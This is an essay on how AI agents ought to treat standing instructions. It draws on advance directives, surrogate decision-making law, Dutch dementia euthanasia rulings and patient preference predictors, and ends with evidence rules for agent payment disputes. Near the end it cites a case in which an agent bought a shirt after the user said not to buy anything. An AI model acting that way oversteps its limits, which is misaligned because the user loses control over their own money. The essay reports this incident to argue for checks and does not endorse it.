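*An Unconscious Patient with a DNR Tattoo* (Holt, Sarmento and colleagues, 2017) describes a 70-year-old man who arrived unconscious at a Florida hospital with "Do Not Resuscitate" tattooed on his chest. "Not" was underlined, and what looked like his signature was tattooed below. The doctors at first decided not to follow the tattoo, because they did not want to choose an irreversible path while uncertain. They gave him antibiotics, fluids and other treatment, and called the hospital's ethics consultants.

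The consultants advised following the tattoo because it most likely expressed what the patient wanted. Social workers then found his official Florida do-not-resuscitate order, which matched the tattoo. He died that night, and no one tried to resuscitate him.

The consultants guessed correctly, but a tattoo alone is weak evidence. A 2012 case report described a 59-year-old man who had "D.N.R." tattooed on his chest after losing a poker bet, but who did want resuscitation. A tattoo can't show whether its owner understood the consequences or still agrees, and removing it is much harder than getting it. Florida's form requires signatures from a physician and the patient (or someone entitled to sign for them), and the patient can revoke it at any time.

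Like the tattoo, Mara's remark in March that she would "take anything by the lake" gives her agent some idea of what she wants, so the agent may use it to rank houses. But the agent should not pay for one until she has confirmed an instruction with a price, dates and refund terms. The confirmed instruction also needs a record outside the chat, so that it isn't lost as Summer Yue's apparently was.

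### How long preferences last

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma et al., 2014) reviewed studies that asked people about their treatment preferences more than once. Of the 24 studies with enough data, 17 found that more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill patients had more stable preferences than older people without a serious illness. People who had already planned their care also had more stable preferences. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. Most standing instructions to AI agents are requests for action, so people may be more likely to change their minds about them than about refusals.

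Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argued that living wills, which give instructions about future treatment, had failed and that governments should stop promoting them. For a living will to work, people have to write one, know what they will want, and express it clearly. The document then has to reach the right doctors, who have to follow it. Fagerlin and Schneider found evidence of failure at every step. Fewer than one American in five had a living will. In an analysis of 11 studies, 71% of preferences were stable, and the rest changed, sometimes within two years. Fagerlin and Schneider recommended naming a proxy, a trusted person who would decide instead, and the President's Council on Bioethics also favored this. Dresser (2004), in *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, added that most written instructions are too general to help at the bedside.

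Later studies were more favorable to living wills. Silveira, Kim and Langa (2010) studied older Americans who had died. Among those who had lost capacity, needed a treatment decision and had requested limited care in a living will, 83% received it. Of the ten who had asked for all possible care, only five got it. Relatives supplied the data after the death, and doctors might have limited treatment for many of these patients even without a living will.

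A randomized trial by Detering and colleagues (2010) in an Australian hospital is stronger evidence. Among the patients who died within six months, staff knew and followed the wishes of 86% of those who had received help with planning, compared with 30% of the others. However, the help was mostly guided conversations that included the family, so the trial doesn't show that a form alone would have worked. Its results are compatible with Fagerlin and Schneider's advice.

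Software can easily fix some of these failures, though it can't stop people from changing their minds. An agent always has the instruction at hand, and it can ask what a vague phrase means on the day the person uses it.

### Earlier values or present interests

The philosophical dispute is about patients who seem to want something different from what they once decided. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that we respect people's choices, even those that are bad for them, because autonomy lets people shape their whole lives by their own values. A common view, that we respect choices because people usually know their own interests best, can't explain why we let people smoke even when they believe they shouldn't. Someone who writes a directive about dementia is shaping their life by their own values, so on Dworkin's view the directive should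 bind even if the patient later pleads for treatment.

Dworkin supported this with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. Suppose he does beg, and we know that he will be appalled tomorrow if he gets the blood. Dworkin thought doctors should give it to him if he is competent when he begs, but not if an accident has temporarily deranged him. The patient's present wish and future regret are the same in both cases, so the difference must be that only a competent change of mind cancels the earlier decision.

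In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, she argued that a decision can affect only the patient's present and future, so it is pointless to serve interests the patient no longer has. She also doubted that people can predict what their own lives with dementia would be like.

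Dworkin and Dresser's best-known test case is Margo, a woman with dementia who is plainly happy. Suppose she had earlier refused all life-prolonging treatment and now has pneumonia. Dworkin would withhold antibiotics, while Dresser would treat her.

The best reply to Dresser is that people care about more than their experiences. A sailor may want his boat preserved after his death, and preserving it can still be something done for him. Margo's wish not to end her life in dementia may be similar. If present contentment always overrode earlier wishes, nobody could make an effective decision about their life with dementia.

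The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska gives the best reply to Dworkin. Many people with moderate Alzheimer's disease still value things, such as their family ties, but can no longer work out how to act on those values. Jaworska argues that they need help doing so, and that others have no right to set their present values aside. I find this persuasive for a patient like Margo if she still has such values, but it doesn't refute Dworkin's point about temporary derangement.

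The law has moved some way toward Dresser's view. In *Re PW* (2021), an English judge held that people can invalidate an advance decision by saying or doing something clearly inconsistent with it, even after they lose capacity. Under the US model law, if a patient is asking for life-sustaining treatment, doctors can't withdraw it on their own finding that she lacks capacity, because a court must make that finding.

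Most users of agents are competent, and the dispute hardly arises for them. Dworkin accepted that when a competent person changes their mind, the new decision overrides the earlier one, so if Mara contradicts her March instruction in June, the agent should do what she wants in June. Most standing instructions also have little to do with how someone wants their life as a whole to go. "Any house under $6,000" is mainly Mara's forecast of what she will want, and an agent should set a forecast aside when it gets better evidence, such as a new answer from her.

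### The Dutch euthanasia case

In the Netherlands, a doctor may end a patient's life based on a written request the patient made before losing the ability to express their will. Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, describes the first prosecution of a doctor under the 2002 euthanasia law. The patient, a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, was determined to avoid the fate of her mother, who had spent years in a nursing home with dementia.

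Her first directive asked for euthanasia while she was "still somewhat competent" and could no longer live at home. About a year before her death she changed this to "when I consider the time right", and added that it should happen at her request. She often told her family that she wanted to die, "but not now". After she moved to a nursing home, her husband asked the doctor there to carry out the directive. The doctor asked the patient several times whether she wanted to die, and she gave answers like "not now, it has not gotten that bad yet!"

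The doctor consulted two independent physicians, one of them a psychiatrist. She then secretly put a sedative in the patient's coffee. The patient woke during the injection and tried to sit up, and her family helped hold her down while the doctor finished.

The committee that reviews euthanasia cases found that the two versions of the directive contradicted each other. It concluded that the doctor should have erred on the side of caution because death is irreversible. A disciplinary board reprimanded her, and an appeal board reduced this to a warning. The criminal court acquitted her, reasoning that the directive would have been pointless if it had required the patient to make another request later.

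In April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld the acquittal. It held that a written request can be enough if it specifically asks for euthanasia in advanced dementia, and that doctors may interpret it in light of other evidence of the patient's intentions. The patient must still be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must also refuse if the patient's words or behavior show that her condition isn't the one she described in the request. A doctor who expects unpredictable behavior may have reason to give medication beforehand. The Court also set aside the disciplinary warning, but its *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) notes that neither ruling had legal consequences for the parties. The procurator general had brought both appeals only to clarify the law.

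People still disagree about which words or behavior should stop a doctor from carrying out euthanasia requested in advance. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020), in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*, conclude that patients who appear content or show a will to live cannot qualify. Yet one physician had seen the patient in this case cheerful, and the patient had said "not now". The courts accepted that she was suffering and no longer understood the question. Buijsen criticizes the Supreme Court for relying on 20-year-old parliamentary papers and never mentioning the human right to life. He adds that nobody established why she rewrote her directive to let her choose the time.

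Of the 947 cases of euthanasia involving dementia that doctors reported from 2012 to 2019, only 14 relied on a written directive. The review committee's caution is the better model for an agent with two conflicting instructions, because Mara's agent can ask her which one she meant, while the doctor could not get a reliable explanation from her patient.

### Instructions to ignore a later refusal

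Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. In a *Ulysses contract*, a person similarly tells others to disregard any refusal he or she makes later. Some people with bipolar disorder want one because they refuse treatment during manic episodes and regret it afterwards. In a British survey by Gergel and colleagues (2021), 82% of the 565 respondents with bipolar disorder who explained their views supported the idea, though people who choose to answer such a survey may be unusually interested in the idea.

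The US model law lets states allow these clauses, but only for mental health care and only during a psychiatric event the person has specified. The clause must be in a separate document. Two witnesses must be physically present and attest that the person understood it and acted voluntarily. According to Ruck Keene, an advance decision in England can't include a binding instruction to ignore later behavior that contradicts it.

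These clauses can protect people from a state of mind they have good reason to distrust. The main objection is that someone else has to decide when that state has begun and may mistake a real change of mind for a symptom. An agent can't tell the two apart from a few text messages.

Self-exclusion from gambling is a closer model for agents. People in Britain can use the GAMSTOP scheme to exclude themselves from licensed gambling websites, and they can't cancel the exclusion before the period they chose ends. The scheme only blocks an activity and doesn't require a diagnosis.

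An agent can reasonably honor a self-binding instruction that blocks or briefly delays an act, if the person confirmed it separately and the trigger is a plain fact such as the time of day. For example, Mara could ask the agent to hold any message she writes to her estranged brother after 10 p.m. until morning, even if she insists on sending it sooner, though she could still call him herself.

An AI agent should not carry out an irreversible act if the person now refuses it. Agency law supports this, because under section 3.10 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal can generally revoke an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to. If Mara writes "book it even if I say no" and later says no, the agent no longer has authority to book.

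### Rules for standing instructions

The cases above support five rules:

1. **Specific scope.** The instruction should name the act, the trigger and the limits. The agent should describe a concrete case that would trigger it and ask whether that is what the person means.
2. **An expiry date the person has chosen.** The agent should send a reminder before the date, so that nobody loses an instruction by accident, as XB nearly did.
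3. **Renewal after a material change.** A change is material if it removes a reason for the instruction, as the woman's change of faith did. The record should therefore include the reason. AP2's signed limits have no standard field for it.
4. **Withdrawal easier than grant.** A grant may need a face scan, but "stop" should work in any words. If the agent isn't sure who said it, it should pause and check.
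5. **A fresh question when the person did not foresee the case.** If nobody answers, the agent should not act.

The asking rule, p × L × d > c, helps set the expiry date, because the chance p that the person would refuse grows with the age of the instruction. Suppose people change their minds at a constant monthly rate r. While p is small, it is about r × t after t months, so the agent should ask again once

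t > c / (r × L × d)

If 71% of preferences last two years, r, the rate at which preferences change, is about 1.4% a month. Suppose an unwanted act costs $1,000, a question costs $20, and a good prompt catches 75.8% of unwanted acts, as in the ledger study. The agent can then rely on the instruction for a little under two months before asking again. If the potential loss doubles, that time halves. The rate is a placeholder because it comes from medical preferences. Developers could measure their own by recording how often people change an instruction when asked to renew it.

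### An old instruction to sell shares

In February, a user named Ravi told his agent, "If my shares fall by 20%, sell them." He gave no expiry date. The price was $50 then, rose to $60 in July, and had fallen to $48 by September.

Ravi's shares have fallen 20% from their peak, but only 4% since February. He bought them years ago at $40, and they are still worth 20% more than that. His instruction could refer to any of these three starting points. The agent should have asked him in February which one he meant, and it should not sell now.

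Suppose Ravi says he meant the February price but doesn't otherwise renew the instruction, and a few days later the shares reach $40, the trigger he chose. A sale is still irreversible in the sense used here. He could buy the shares back, but perhaps at a higher price, and he might owe tax on other shares he has to sell with them. The instruction is seven months old and has about a 9.5% chance of being out of date. If an unwanted sale would cost him $1,000, asking is worth about $72. That is well above the $20 cost of asking, so the agent should ask first.

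Other facts would change the answer:

| What happened | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The price reached $40 three weeks after a clear instruction, and nothing else changed | Sell, and tell Ravi immediately |
| The company split each share into two, so the price halved | Keep the shares, and adjust the trigger to $20 |
| Ravi bought more of the shares in June | Ask, because he may have changed his mind |
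| Another company offered to buy the shares at $55 | Ask, because he did not foresee a takeover |
| He wrote "leave my investments alone for now" | Keep the shares until he says otherwise |

An English court would probably not find the June purchase *clearly* inconsistent with the instruction. That high standard makes sense when the patient can no longer answer, but Ravi can, so a reasonable doubt is enough to justify asking him.

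If Ravi doesn't reply, the agent should keep the shares, and they may fall further. Someone who can't afford that loss shouldn't rely on a chat instruction. In February, the agent could have offered to place a *stop order* with Ravi's broker, which triggers a sale when the price falls to a set level. Many brokers let these orders expire after a few months, so Ravi would also have to renew it to keep it in force. But in a sudden crash, shares under an ordinary stop order can sell far below the trigger price. Ravi could add a minimum price, but then the shares might not sell at all.

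Asking has a drawback too. Ravi may have given the instruction because he knows he holds on to losing investments for too long, as many people do. In *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?*, Odean (1998) studied 10,000 brokerage accounts and found that investors sold 14.8% of the gains they could have taken but only 9.8% of the losses. When the agent asks, Ravi may well say, "Let's wait a bit." The agent can show him his February message and the reason he gave for it. If he still says no, it should keep the shares.

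## Acting when the person cannot be asked

Ravi might not answer his agent's question about the shares because he is on a plane, or because he had a stroke that morning. The agent cannot tell which from his silence, but the two situations are very different in law.

Someone who is offline can still decide once a message gets through, and nobody else gains the right to decide in the meantime. If Mara is on a ten-hour flight, her sister can't approve the lake house for her, however well she knows Mara's taste, unless Mara has given her that power. Only people who lack capacity need a *surrogate*, someone legally entitled to decide for them. If a person has lost capacity, for instance through a coma or advanced dementia, others can try to follow the views that person once had. An adult who has never had capacity, for instance because of a profound intellectual disability from birth, has likes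 and dislikes but may never have formed a view on the decision at hand.

An agent is in a poor position to tell whether someone lacks capacity. *MCA 2005 s1* (2005), the opening section of the English Act, requires everyone to presume that a person has capacity unless it is established otherwise, and an unwise decision does not prove incapacity. An agent should therefore not infer incapacity from silence, odd messages or a foolish purchase. If a hospital or relative reports that Mara has lost capacity, the agent should pause all irreversible acts while it checks the report and the documents of anyone who claims to speak for her. Agency law supports this pause, because under section 3.08 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent's authority generally ends once it has notice that the principal's loss of capacity is permanent, unless the principal provided otherwise in writing.

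### How the law ranks the evidence

US courts usually look first for a decision the patient made while competent. Without one, many use *substituted judgment*, deciding as the patient would have. If nobody can tell what the patient would have decided, they use *best interests*, or what is best for the patient overall. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that others should follow that choice.

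In *In re Quinlan* (1976), Karen Quinlan's father asked to have her respirator disconnected. She was in a persistent vegetative state, showing reflexes but no sign of awareness. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to his request. It held that the only practical way to protect her right to refuse treatment was to let her guardian and family judge whether she would have refused it. Doctors had expected her to die without the respirator, but she breathed on her own and lived until 1985.

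The same court set out a more detailed scheme in *In re Conroy* (1985), a case about an 84-year-old nursing-home resident with a feeding tube. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990) summarizes its three tests:

| Evidence of the patient's wishes | When a surrogate may end treatment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that she would have refused | No further condition |
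| Some trustworthy evidence, but not enough to be clear | The pain and suffering of a prolonged life markedly outweigh its satisfactions |
| No trustworthy evidence | Her suffering would make the treatment inhumane |

If a case meets none of these tests, treatment continues.

Courts have disagreed about how to decide for people who never had capacity. In 1977 the highest court of Massachusetts let doctors withhold chemotherapy from Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with a profound intellectual disability, after asking what he would have chosen if competent. Four years later New York's highest court called that kind of question unrealistic in the case of John Storar, whose disability was also lifelong, and refused to let his blood transfusions stop. I think the New York court had the better argument. A prediction of what someone would choose has to be based on some past choices, and without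 them it is a judgment about the person's interests.

England uses a best-interests test throughout, but the person's wishes are part of it. Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires the decision-maker to first consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when. The decision-maker must also consider the person's past and present wishes, especially written ones, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced the person's decision. They must help the person take part as far as possible and, where practicable, consult carers and anyone the person has named. The question of whether and when capacity will return is especially important for developers. If Mara will wake from an anesthetic at four and the owner is holding the house until six, the decision can wait until she can make it herself.

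### Why courts demand more proof before ending treatment

Nancy Cruzan had been in a persistent vegetative state since a car crash in 1983, and her parents wanted to end her tube feeding. About a year before the crash, she had told a housemate that she would not want to live as a "vegetable", and this was the main evidence of her wishes. Missouri's supreme court required clear and convincing evidence and decided that the conversation was not enough. The U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution allows a state to set that standard, but it did not require other states to adopt it.

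The Court reasoned that a standard of proof determines who bears the risk of a mistake. A mistaken decision to continue treatment keeps the patient alive, so new evidence, a medical advance or a change in the law may allow someone to correct it, but nobody can correct a mistaken decision to end treatment. The Court added that even loving relatives are not entirely disinterested, since they may not want to watch the patient go on living in such a state.

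New evidence turned up when former co-workers remembered other conversations with Cruzan. A Missouri judge approved her parents' request, and she died in December 1990.

Justice Brennan objected in dissent that, for the patient, a mistake in either direction is irrevocable. If Cruzan would have refused treatment, nobody could give back the years she spent receiving it. The objection is serious because the Court's argument holds only if waiting preserves the choice without causing too much harm. Waiting may cause too much harm when the patient is in severe pain, and the *Conroy* court made exceptions for such cases.

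The California Supreme Court's *Conservatorship of Wendland* (2001) applied similar reasoning to a conscious patient. Robert Wendland had severe brain damage after a crash. His wife, who was his court-appointed conservator (guardian), wanted to end his tube feeding, but his mother and sister objected. Relatives recalled him saying that he would not want to live if he could not talk or feed himself. When a doctor later questioned him using a yes/no board, he gave plausible answers to most questions but did not answer when asked whether he wanted to die.

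The court required clear and convincing evidence that ending treatment matched either the patient's wishes or his best interests, because "the decision to treat is reversible" and the decision to withdraw treatment is not. It found no such evidence for either. The court limited this rule to conservators who want to withdraw life support from conscious patients who left no formal instructions and chose no representative. It was more willing to trust a representative the patient had chosen, since people presumably pick someone in whom they have great confidence.

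### Why some acts need a court

Some acts require a judge's approval even when the family has strong evidence. The standard example is sterilizing a person who lacks capacity. The operation permanently removes the ability to have children, the person may be unable to object, and the relatives who ask for it may be acting partly on their own worries about a pregnancy. The government and doctors also have a long record of abusing the procedure, as with the Relf sisters in Alabama.

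The California Supreme Court noted in *Wendland* that it already required clear and convincing evidence for sterilization, under its 1985 decision in *Conservatorship of Valerie N.* That decision struck down a complete ban on sterilizing people under conservatorship because the ban denied women with developmental disabilities a choice that other women had. The court still rejected the parents' request because they had not shown that less intrusive contraception would fail.

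A judge's approval protects the person only if there is a real hearing. In 1971 an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to sterilize her 15-year-old daughter on the day he received it, without a hearing or a lawyer for the girl. Doctors told the girl they were removing her appendix, and she learned the truth only after she had married and failed to become pregnant. A court can provide an independent lawyer for the person, evidence that the other side can challenge, and a search for less drastic options.

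Before arranging an act of this kind at a surrogate's request, an agent should require the court order and check it with the court. It should also be wary when a surrogate would gain from an ordinary irreversible act. If a son who manages his mother's affairs tells the agent to sell him her house, the agent should wait until someone independent has approved the sale.

### Helping the person decide

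Disability-rights advocates object that this system begins by taking the decision away from the person. They favor *supported decision-making*, in which people choose supporters who explain the options and help them communicate, but make the decision themselves. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to provide such support. The committee that monitors the convention said in 2014 that support should replace decision-making by surrogates. If nobody can establish what a person wants, the committee said, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than on the person's best interests.

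One argument is that everyone gets help with hard decisions, but people with disabilities can lose their rights because they need it. In 2013 a Virginia judge heard the case of Jenny Hatch, a 29-year-old woman with Down syndrome who was living in a group home against her wishes. He let her live with the friends she had chosen, appointed them her guardians for one year, and told them to help her make her own decisions.

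Supporters can also steer the person they help, and they cannot help a patient in a coma decide. For such a patient, the committee's "best interpretation" looks much like substituted judgment. But for people who can communicate even a little, the case for supporting them is strong, and English law already requires all practicable steps to help someone decide before anyone treats them as unable to.

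*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues that digital tools should help people choose and not only infer what they prefer. An agent can explain a decision in short sentences or pictures, repeat it as often as needed and ask again at the time of day when the person is most alert. It should also keep the person's own answers, so that others can check whether the agent steered the person toward them.

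### How often surrogates guess right

In 2006 Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies that asked patients what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs (*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates were right 68% of the time (95% confidence interval 63% to 72%). They did better on scenarios involving the patient's current health (79%) than on dementia (58%).

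A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found nearly the same level of agreement, with a median of 71% and half of the results between 64% and 75%.

*I Wish I Knew* reports that surrogates chosen in advance by the patient are not noticeably better than other surrogates at predicting the patient's wishes. It also reports that earlier conversations about end-of-life care may not improve accuracy, though one small study from 1994 found that they did. This weakens the *Wendland* court's suggestion that a chosen representative can be presumed to know what the patient wants. A better reason to defer to that person is that the patient chose them to make the decision.

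Accuracy figures can also make surrogates seem better at predicting patients' wishes than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered treatments for a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so assuming that every patient did would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates were right 87% of the time about a procedure to remove the clot, but only two of the 11 surrogates who would have agreed to it were paired with a patient who wanted it.

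#### Acting or waiting

Suppose that an act the person wants is worth 1, an act she doesn't want costs 3, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting on a prediction that is right 68% of the time has an expected value of

0.68 × 1 − 0.32 × 3 = −0.28

The prediction must be right 75% of the time for acting to break even. Acting is worth 0.16 at the 79% accuracy surrogates reached for current health, and −0.68 at the 58% they reached for dementia. The calculation must use the accuracy of "act" predictions alone. For the clot removal, 2 in 11 of those were right, so acting would have been worth about −2.27 despite the overall accuracy of 87%.

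At 68%, if the person will never be able to answer, waiting is better unless the loss from delay exceeds 0.28. If she is only offline, the agent can wait, ask her and then do what she wants, which is worth 0.68 minus the loss from delay. Acting without her is then justified only if that loss exceeds 0.96.

If a wrong act does k times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent must be right k / (k + 1) of the time to break even. For Mara's house, k is about 8.3 (5,000/600), so the agent would need to be right about 89% of the time. Surrogates rarely predict that well, even for people they have known for decades.

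### Software that predicts what a person would choose

Since surrogates often guess wrong, researchers have proposed using software to help them. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would use surveys to find out what people similar to the patient, in characteristics such as age, religion and education, prefer. Critics replied that relying on group statistics doesn't respect the individual. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes training a language model on the patient's own writing and records.

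*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (TUM, 2025) describes the first working test, which used simpler machine learning. Three models were built from survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland, using demographic facts, information likely to be in medical records, or richer personal information. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation after cardiac arrest better than that person's partner did. The best accuracy was 70.6%, below the 75% break-even point, so acting on that model's predictions would have an expected value of about −0.18.

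NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype that learns from their answers to scenarios. If agreement were as high for real decisions by people who later lost capacity, it would be well above the 75% break-even point. So far, the result shows that the software can predict the choices of people who have just told it what matters to them.

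Some other high figures measure accuracy relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations of real people, built from two-hour interviews, that scored about 85% on this measure when those people answered again two weeks later. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes another dataset, in which simulations built from more than 500 answers per person were right 71.7% of the time, or about 87.7% relative to the people's own consistency. That implies that the people matched their own earlier answers only about 82% of the time. At that level of consistency, a relative score of 85% would mean an accuracy of about 70%.

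*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that if a patient's messages contain a relevant statement, the family should read it directly, with its date and context, instead of relying on a personalized patient preference predictor (P4). If the messages contain no such statement, the predictor fills the gap with patterns from other people's text, in a voice that sounds like the patient's. Marchegiani proposes software that retrieves the patient's own statements for and against a treatment and leaves the decision to the family and doctors.

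The dilemma is slightly too simple, because a person's pattern of choices can also be evidence. Mara may never have written that she dislikes nonrefundable bookings, but a model could reasonably infer it if she has paid extra for free cancellation on each of her last nine trips. The agent can still list those trips so that whoever has to decide can judge the inference. For irreversible acts, I would therefore prefer Marchegiani's approach, extended to past choices as well as past statements.

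More accurate predictions would not remove the other objections. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that Black and Hispanic patients in the US are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine, and software trained on such records may reproduce the gap. A predictor also can't work out for people which of their preferences to live by, and a speaker at a conference of the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law (2025) argued that autonomy lets people do this as well as have their preferences satisfied.

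Earp and colleagues reply that critics should compare predictors with real surrogates, who also make mistakes and whom some patients lack. That is a good reason to keep testing predictors. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but they wanted to decide how to use its predictions, and some feared that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care.

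### Why a prediction is only evidence

An agent's model of Mara can be evidence of what she wants, but even a correct prediction of her decision is not her consent.

A surrogate using substituted judgment predicts what the patient would choose, but the prediction only guides the decision. The surrogate's right to decide comes from the patient, a statute or a court, and the surrogate has to answer for the decision. Earp and colleagues likewise treat the output of software that predicts patients' preferences as one more source of evidence, and want people to remain responsible for treatment decisions. An AI agent that relied on its own prediction would supply the evidence, judge it and carry out the act, with nobody else to catch a mistake.

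Other people may also mistake the agent's guess for Mara's decision. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that software imitating a person may stay within a broad permission and still do something the person would not have endorsed, while those who receive its messages assume the person did endorse it. This mistake becomes more likely as the imitation gets closer. *From Role to Person* (2026) goes further and says that an agent standing in for an absent person should never commit actions on their behalf. That rule is too strict for AI agents in general, because Mara can authorize an agent to act in her absence, but it is right for acts supported only by a prediction.

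Mara could tell her agent, "While I'm away, do what you think I'd want, up to $200." The agent's authority then comes from her instruction, and it uses predictions only to fill in the details. She can also review its predictions and decide for herself before she is out of reach. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that the software could draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve. Similarly, Mara's agent could get an answer more reliable than any prediction by asking her before her flight, "Should I let the house go if your father's hospital calls with a date?"

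### What to do when nobody answers

When a patient can't answer in an acute emergency and relatives can't establish the patient's presumed wishes, doctors act in the patient's best interests, according to TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* This rule covers only treatment that can't wait, and it doesn't override a refusal the doctors know about. In *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a Canadian surgeon found tumors in a woman's uterus during a Caesarean section and tied her tubes, since another pregnancy would have been dangerous. The court held him liable because he could have waited and asked her when she woke up.

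English courts have applied much the same rule to property. In 1874 a railway company recovered the cost of stabling a horse that nobody had collected from the station, which had kept the horse available for its owner. In 1921 another company had to pay damages for selling a delayed load of tomatoes that was starting to rot, because it could have contacted the owner first and left the decision to them.

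An agent that can't reach the person should do the following:

1. **Preserve the choice.** Ask for a longer hold, save a copy, pause a scheduled deletion or leave the message as a draft.
2. **Try to reach the person.** Use more than one channel, then contact anyone she has named for this purpose, and keep a record of each attempt. The agent should tell that contact only what they need to know to find her.
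3. **Act only to prevent a greater irreversible loss.** The loss must be likely to happen before she can answer and clearly larger than the harm if the act turns out to be unwanted. The agent should choose the least drastic act that prevents it, stay within the access she gave it, and respect any refusal it knows about.

Suppose Mara is on her ten-hour flight when a storage company warns that it will erase ten years of her photos at midnight because her card has expired. The agent should first ask for an extension and try to download the photos. If neither works, it may use another card she has given it to pay the $12 fee. She can't recover the $12, but she would lose far more if the agent wrongly let the photos be erased. If she has told it to let the account lapse, it should not pay.

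Booking the lake house fails the third condition, because an unwanted booking would be far worse for Mara than missing the house. If the hold is due to expire during the flight, the agent should ask the owner for more time. If it can't get an extension, it should not book the house, even if its model of her gives an 85% chance that she would say yes.

As soon as Mara lands, the agent should tell her what it did, what it left undone, how it tried to reach her, and why it thought the photos couldn't wait. If she disagrees, it should ask her for a rule to follow next time.

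## Settling disputes after the act

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy anything. The agent buys one anyway, and the user disputes the charge. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task the user set.

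The retailer may simply have received a valid access token that the user approved weeks earlier, while the instruction stayed with the agent's provider. Luitel lists what would connect the records:

1. A signed record that ties the user's account to one agent and one task.
2. Limits for that task in a form that other companies' software can apply, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase".
3. A task reference, which is a random code that every company stores with its own record.
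4. A check against the limits before each action, including at checkout.
5. Logs that reveal any later change.

The check at checkout would have blocked the sale and prevented the dispute. The other items matter when that check is missing or fails. The user approves the structured limits before the agent starts, and the provider keeps the original request so that investigators can spot errors in how it was translated into those limits. AP2's mandates supply some of this evidence, but Luitel points out that AP2 doesn't specify who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. S. 5051 would require agents to keep records, but it wouldn't require a chain of evidence across companies.

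Retailers have little reason to join such a scheme, because they earn money from the sale either way. They would have more reason if they lost disputes for lack of evidence, and that depends on who has to prove what.

### Who must prove what

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law that every US state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, software can form a contract even if no human reviewed its actions or the terms. The shirt buyer therefore can't escape the order just by showing that he never saw it. As of Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), courts had not yet applied ordinary agency law to AI agents. For the firm, a threshold question was whether the agent had stayed within the authority the consumer gave it.

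Section 10 of UETA lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent avoid the result if that agent provided no way to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. Merchants can't remove this right by contract. The rule would protect a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page.

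The shirt buyer made no such error, because he gave a correct instruction and his own agent disobeyed it. He could argue that the agent belongs to its provider, but section 10 deals mainly with the other party's software. Most shops also show a confirmation page, and if his agent clicked through it, the shop offered a chance to correct the order.

Payment law is separate from contract law, and it starts from rules that favor the customer:

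| Payment | Who must prove what | What changes if the customer gave someone access |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card or bank transfer | The bank must prove that the customer authorized the transfer | The customer is liable for that person's transfers until they tell the bank to stop accepting them |
| US credit card | The card issuer must prove that the use was authorized | The customer is liable if the person had actual, implied or apparent authority |
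| EU payment | The payment company must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly, and a log showing use of the card or login isn't necessarily enough | The customer may lose protection by sharing passwords against the bank's terms, if this was intentional or grossly negligent |

The first row comes from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it. Under the regulation's official commentary, a customer is fully liable when a relative or co-worker who has the customer's card exceeds the authority given. If the same rule covers AI agents, the shirt buyer loses a dispute with his bank even with perfect proof that he said not to buy.

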